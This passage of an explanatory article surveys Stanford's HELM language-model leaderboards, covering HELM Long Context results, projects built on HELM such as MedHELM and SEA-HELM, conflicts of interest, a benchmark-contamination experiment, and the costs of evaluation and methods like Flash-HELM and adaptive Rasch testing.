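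HELM's own figure for Qwen2.5 72B looks odd, though. The model scored less than three points higher than the 7B version, which got 52.4%, while Llama 3.1 70B beat its 8B version by almost 23 points. Something may have gone wrong in testing the larger Qwen model, perhaps in extracting its answers, but the published comparison doesn't show whether it did. HELM also used Together AI's "Turbo" versions of the Llama and Qwen models, which have lower numerical precision, so the scores may not match those of the original weights.

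### HELM Long Context

In September 2025, *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) applied the same approach to very long inputs, using five tasks with 100 instances each. In two tasks, the relevant passages were mixed in with hundreds of irrelevant ones. In another two, the model had to summarise a novel or answer questions about its plot. In the last, it had to find and copy out a specific item from a long conversation, such as the sixth riddle about cars.

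The results table has eleven models, though the post's text mentions ten. GPT-4.1 came first with a mean score of 0.588. No model scored above 0.256 on the copying task, which would be easy for an ordinary computer program. The models' order was close to their order on HELM Capabilities, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean the same order). The group included small and large models from the same families, so some of that agreement is probably because larger models tend to do better at most things.

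The inputs were at most 128,000 tokens long, counted roughly by splitting the text at spaces. The models accepted between 300,000 and 10 million tokens, so the results don't show how well the models use their full capacity. The novels had their characters' names changed so that models couldn't answer from memory, but one sample prompt opens with "The InGen Incident" and is easy to recognise as *Jurassic Park*.

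In these results, tasks with a wider spread of scores had more effect on the mean score ranking. The models ranged only from 0.110 to 0.176 on summarisation, so that task barely affected the ranking, but from 0.35 to 0.70 on one of the hidden-passage tasks. Llama 4 Maverick, which was consistently good without standing out, came fifth by mean score but would have come second by mean win rate. Neither ranking is very reliable, because the mean scores of second and fifth place differed by only 0.011, equivalent to five or six correct answers out of 500.

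### Which models got in, and when the updates stopped

CRFM became more selective over time about which models it tested. For HELM Classic, it tried to test every model it could access. HELM Capabilities started with the flagship models of mainstream providers, and Mai and Attia picked models that had done well on that leaderboard.

Each leaderboard had its own version numbers, separate from those of the Python package. HELM Lite 1.1.0, for instance, added Phi-2 and Mistral Medium, and 1.2.0 added Llama 3 and several others. The website lets readers switch between versions and marks old ones as out of date. The version is essential for interpreting a mean win rate, because each batch of new models changes every model's score.

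| Leaderboard | Launch | Latest known update |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Classic | November 2022 | Version 0.4.0, which added Mistral, around the launch of HELM Lite |
| HELM Lite | December 2023 | Version 1.9.0, October 2024 |
| HELM MMLU | May 2024 | Version 1.4.0, 2024 |
| HELM Capabilities | March 2025 | GPT-4.1 added by September 2025 |
| HELM Long Context | September 2025 | The launch version |

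The date for HELM Lite comes from files on a Stanford NLP server. The previous version's files are six weeks older, so updates were still frequent in autumn 2024. CRFM moved leaderboard news out of the package's release notes after version 0.5.2, so there may have been later versions of HELM Lite and HELM MMLU that the notes don't list. HELM Capabilities was still described as one of the project's three flagship leaderboards in a copy of the project description that Ecosyste.ms stored in November 2025. The leaderboard could take new models until maintenance mode began in June 2026.

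## Who else uses HELM, and can evaluation stay open and independent?

CRFM no longer adds models to HELM's leaderboards, but other groups still use HELM's code, published results and name. Well-documented users include IBM, AI Singapore (a national AI programme) and a team of medical researchers. Each built tests for a subject or region that HELM covered poorly.

### Companies, hospitals and governments

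In *Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024), Zhang, Takeuchi and colleagues at IBM added 25 public datasets to HELM: ten on finance, seven on law, three on climate and five on cyber security. Some datasets needed new methods. For example, HELM has no official support for tests that ask a model to find names in a text, so the team had models list each name with its type, such as "New York (location)", and wrote a metric to score the lists.

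They tested 13 models, including IBM's own Granite. Granite's training data included company filings from EDGAR, the US financial regulator's database, and some of the finance tests also use text from such filings. This may have helped Granite, although other models could have been trained on the same public documents.

MedHELM is a larger extension, with 37 evaluations of work such as writing up a patient's visit, explaining care instructions and scheduling. Its team argued that near-perfect scores on medical licensing exams are a poor guide to how well a model does this kind of work. According to Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, the team's members were researchers from Stanford's biomedical informatics centre, Stanford Health Care and Microsoft. Mai and many others co-wrote the team's paper, which *Nature Medicine* published in March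 2026. Of the nine models they compared, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini did best, each with a win rate of about 66%.

MedHELM now has its own Python package, which contains HELM's core engine. Version 0.8.0 came out in September 2026, more than three months after HELM entered maintenance mode, so part of HELM's code is still in active development under another name. The package's description calls MedHELM "independently developed", but Stanford is still heavily involved.

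Other researchers use HELM's published results without running its code. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024), which combines individual questions from many tests, uses HELM's results to cover a wider range of models than Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard offered, including closed ones.

The clearest link to a government is in Singapore, where the National Research Foundation funded SEA-HELM. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that was inspired by HELM and only later connected to HELM's code. Native speakers helped plan and build the tests. When the team adapted IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, they removed instructions about capital letters because these make no sense in Thai or Tamil. A model also loses points if it follows an instruction but answers in the wrong language.

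By September 2026, SEA-HELM covered seven languages and ran each model eight times, where the original had used single runs. In *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore used it to score its own SEA-LION models, which it had built from NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The larger one scored 63.44, compared with 49.30 for the NVIDIA model it was tested against. AI Singapore writes the tests, runs the leaderboard and trains some of the models listed there.

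For the smaller model, the report's summary gives an improvement from 46.06 to 51.57, but 46.06 is the score for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Nemotron 3 Nano, from the family that SEA-LION started from, scored 46.89, which makes the gain 4.7 points instead of 5.5. Readers can find this small difference because the full table is public.

SEA-HELM is a publicly funded research project, so it doesn't show that any regulator relies on HELM scores. Government testers also have alternatives, such as Inspect AI, an evaluation harness that the UK AI Security Institute built.

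### Why should outsiders test models?

CRFM's argument is mainly about public information. In their 2023 policy brief for Stanford HAI, Bommasani, Zhang, Lee and Liang wrote that policymakers, researchers and the public need transparency to understand AI systems and their effects. HELM could provide a common public record, which they considered especially useful for models that are closed or widely used.

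Mai was not an author of that brief, and his own view is hard to isolate because he has mostly written on the subject with others. The fullest statement with his name on it is *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face community article by Avijit Ghosh, Mai, Georgia Channing and Leshem Choshen. They worry that if only the leading labs can afford reliable results on the most expensive tests, evaluation will become concentrated in the companies that build the models. They write that academics, government safety institutes and journalists already run out of money before they reach the technical limits of what they could test.

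This adds a practical problem to CRFM's argument, because outsiders might not be able to afford to check a developer's results even if the developer published its model and every detail of its tests.

### How independent is HELM?

HELM's operators depended on companies, although they were not testing a Stanford product against its competitors. They reached closed models through APIs that the developers control, and companies helped make some of the leaderboards.

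HELM Long Context was a research collaboration with the luxury goods group LVMH, and Stanford HAI's Industrial Affiliate Program paid for it, according to Stanford CRFM's launch post. LVMH had no model on the leaderboard, so it had no obvious reason to favour one. A partner could still influence which abilities get tested, and the post doesn't describe what LVMH contributed.

The conflict of interest is more direct in HELM Arabic, which CRFM made with Arabic.AI. The company's closed model, LLM-X, had the highest mean score and came first on six of the seven tests. Mai and colleagues disclosed the collaboration at the top of their post, and they used existing tests that were already popular with Arabic-language researchers. Those are good safeguards, but the collaborators still had to make choices that could affect the ranking:

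- They gave models no solved examples.
- They labelled the answer choices with Arabic letters.
- They used at most 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each part of a test.
- They turned off step-by-step "thinking" where they could, and left out models that always use it.

The last choice probably matters most. LLM-X came first among models answering without extended reasoning, and a leaderboard that allowed reasoning could well have had a different winner. There is no sign that anyone picked the settings to help LLM-X, but readers can't tell from the published prompts and responses who proposed each setting, or whether the collaborators had already seen results when they chose it.

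HELM Arabic also shows that publishing the prompts doesn't get errors fixed quickly if nobody reads the prompts closely. Anyone could have spotted the missing passages in the first version's prompts, but the correction came almost six months after launch.

### What can't a reader check?

An outsider can check HELM's individual prompts, responses and scores, but it's much harder to tell whether the questions measure the intended ability well.

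*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls HELM Classic one of the better large benchmarks but criticizes it for having only one dataset for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. HELM Classic tested models thoroughly on that dataset, using altered versions of the texts, but a good score on one kind of text is weak evidence of how a model would do on others.

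Readers also can't tell whether a model learned the answers in advance. Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, showed how easy this would be. They took small, old models and trained them directly on HELM Lite's public test questions. In one experiment, they trained a version of BART with 139 million parameters on nine of the ten tests, then compared it with the best scores on the leaderboard in May 2025:

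| Test | Best score on HELM Lite | BART trained on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| MedQA | 86.3% | 91.2% |
| LegalBench | 75.7% | 99.7% |
| MATH | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| OpenBookQA (left out of training) | 97.2% | 0.0% |

BART beat the best model on all nine tests it had been trained on but scored zero on the tenth, OpenBookQA. Random guessing would get about 25% on its four-choice questions, so the zero suggests that BART wasn't answering in the right format.

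This was a deliberate worst case. Hasan and colleagues did the scoring themselves, and CRFM never put the models on the leaderboard, so the experiment doesn't show that any listed model cheated. A model this lopsided would also be easy to spot. Memorisation would be harder to detect in a large, capable model that picked up some test questions from the internet during training, perhaps without its developer knowing. Its memorised answers would look just like answers it had worked out.

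Hasan and colleagues recommend using private or regularly changing tests alongside open ones. Private questions make cheating harder, but they remove the main advantage of HELM's approach, which is that readers can see the question and judge the answer themselves. Readers would have to trust whoever runs the test, so that organisation's independence would matter more. Changing tests partly avoid this problem because the operator can publish old questions after replacing them, but someone has to keep writing new ones.

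### What does evaluation cost?

In 2022, API fees for evaluating a single model on HELM ranged from $85 for OpenAI's code-cushman-001 to $10,926 for AI21's J1-Jumbo. The open models took between 540 and 4,200 GPU hours each. The Hugging Face article puts the total for all 30 models at roughly $100,000. CRFM reported $38,000 in fees and 19,500 GPU hours, which fits that total if a GPU hour cost a little over $3.

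Tests of agents cost much more per question. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine tests, or about $1.84 per attempt. HELM's $100,000 covered more than 17 million queries, at about 0.6 cents each.

One run of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, can cost more than $2,800. Spending more doesn't reliably give better results, because the cost depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools. One agent built on OpenAI's o3 cost $2,828 to run on GAIA and got 28.5% right, while another agent got 57.6% for $1,686.

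These prices are for one run, and agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service test, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent had to succeed in all eight runs. Repeating the whole $40,000 set of agent tests eight times would cost about $320,000. A university group might find $40,000, but it would struggle to find $320,000 every time a few new models came out.

### Can testing be made cheaper?

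#### Use fewer questions for weak models

Perlitz and colleagues proposed Flash-HELM in *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023). It first tests each model on a small number of questions and stops there if the model clearly belongs near the bottom of the ranking. Only models near the top get the full set, because readers are more likely to care whether a model is first or third than whether it is 30th or 35th.

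The researchers tried this on seven models that HELM had recently added. The ranks were very close to those from the full tests, with up to 200 times less computing. The Hugging Face article puts the reduction at 100 to 200 times.

The saving is possible only if users want nothing more than a ranking. Truong and colleagues object that weak models matter too, particularly for safety, and that a small random sample can give a poor estimate of a model's score. A company choosing a cheap model for a simple job, for example, may care a great deal about the models in the lower half of the table.

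#### Choose questions to suit the model

Adaptive testing, which some school and professional exams use, gives harder questions to test-takers who are doing well. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, built a version into HELM using the Rasch model, a formula from exam research. It gives each language model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *z*. The probability of a correct answer is:

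1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *z*)))

If ability and difficulty are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability is 3 points higher, it is about 95%.

The method has two stages. First, the researchers estimate the difficulty of each question from many models' past answers. Then, for a new model, they:

1. start with an estimate of its ability
2. ask the question expected to reveal the most about that ability
3. update the estimate and repeat

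The measure of how much a question reveals is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of getting it right. This is 0.25 when the probability is 50% but only about 0.048 when it is 95%. Easy questions and those that are far too hard waste money because the tester already knows roughly what will happen.

HELM's stored answers made the first stage possible. Truong and colleagues used results for 183 models and more than 78,000 questions, from 22 datasets on five HELM leaderboards. They hid some of the answers and tested whether the formula could predict them. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it assigned the higher probability to the correct one about 83% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from estimates of how hard the questions were, and less from estimates of how good the models were.

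In the first version of their paper, Truong and colleagues report that the approach cut the number of questions needed by roughly half on average, and by up to 86%. Flash-HELM saves far more, but this approach estimates the ability of each model, including the weak ones.

The method has other limits. It treats every answer as right or wrong, so it doesn't directly suit a test like WildBench, which grades conversations from 1 to 10. A new question has no past answers from which to estimate its difficulty. The team trained another model to predict difficulty from a question's text, but this could add error. Leaked questions are also a problem, because a model that has memorised a hard question will appear more able than it is.

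#### Agent tests are harder to shrink

The largest saving for agent tests in the Hugging Face article comes from keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents completed, for much the same reason that adaptive testing avoids very easy and very hard questions. This cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5, which would bring the $40,000 set down to between about $11,000 and $20,000. Running the reduced set eight times would still cost at least $91,000.

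The saving is smaller because each remaining task is still long and expensive. Some tests are even harder to shrink. The Well, a collection of physics simulations, requires the tester to train models from scratch, which takes about 960 hours on a high-end GPU for each new model design. The article found no general way to shrink such tests.

#### Share the results

Different groups often pay to run the same model on the same test. Every Eval Ever, the project behind the audit of HELM's reproducibility, aims to reduce this duplication. Mai helped build the project, which has a common file format for results, software that converts results from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect AI, and a public collection of results. By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 summary results, and Batzner and colleagues estimate that running those evaluations again would cost hundreds of thousands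 of dollars.

The format also records whether the test was run by the model's developer, an independent party or the person submitting the result, so readers can treat a company's score for its own model with more caution. Where the original records allow, contributors can include individual prompts and responses, which lets other researchers study a model's mistakes without paying for another run.

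The Hugging Face article claims that using each expensive result just twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests combined. This seems inconsistent with its own figures. Using a result twice halves the cost, while keeping only medium-difficulty tasks cuts it by 50% to 71%. Sharing results has the advantage of not requiring anyone to drop questions, and testers can combine the two approaches.

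Many of the shared results are also incomplete. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of them don't identify the service or software that ran the model, so two groups may have different scores for the same model and no way to find out why. Somebody still has to pay for the first run of each new model. If only its developer can afford that, everyone who reuses the result is relying on the developer's own test.
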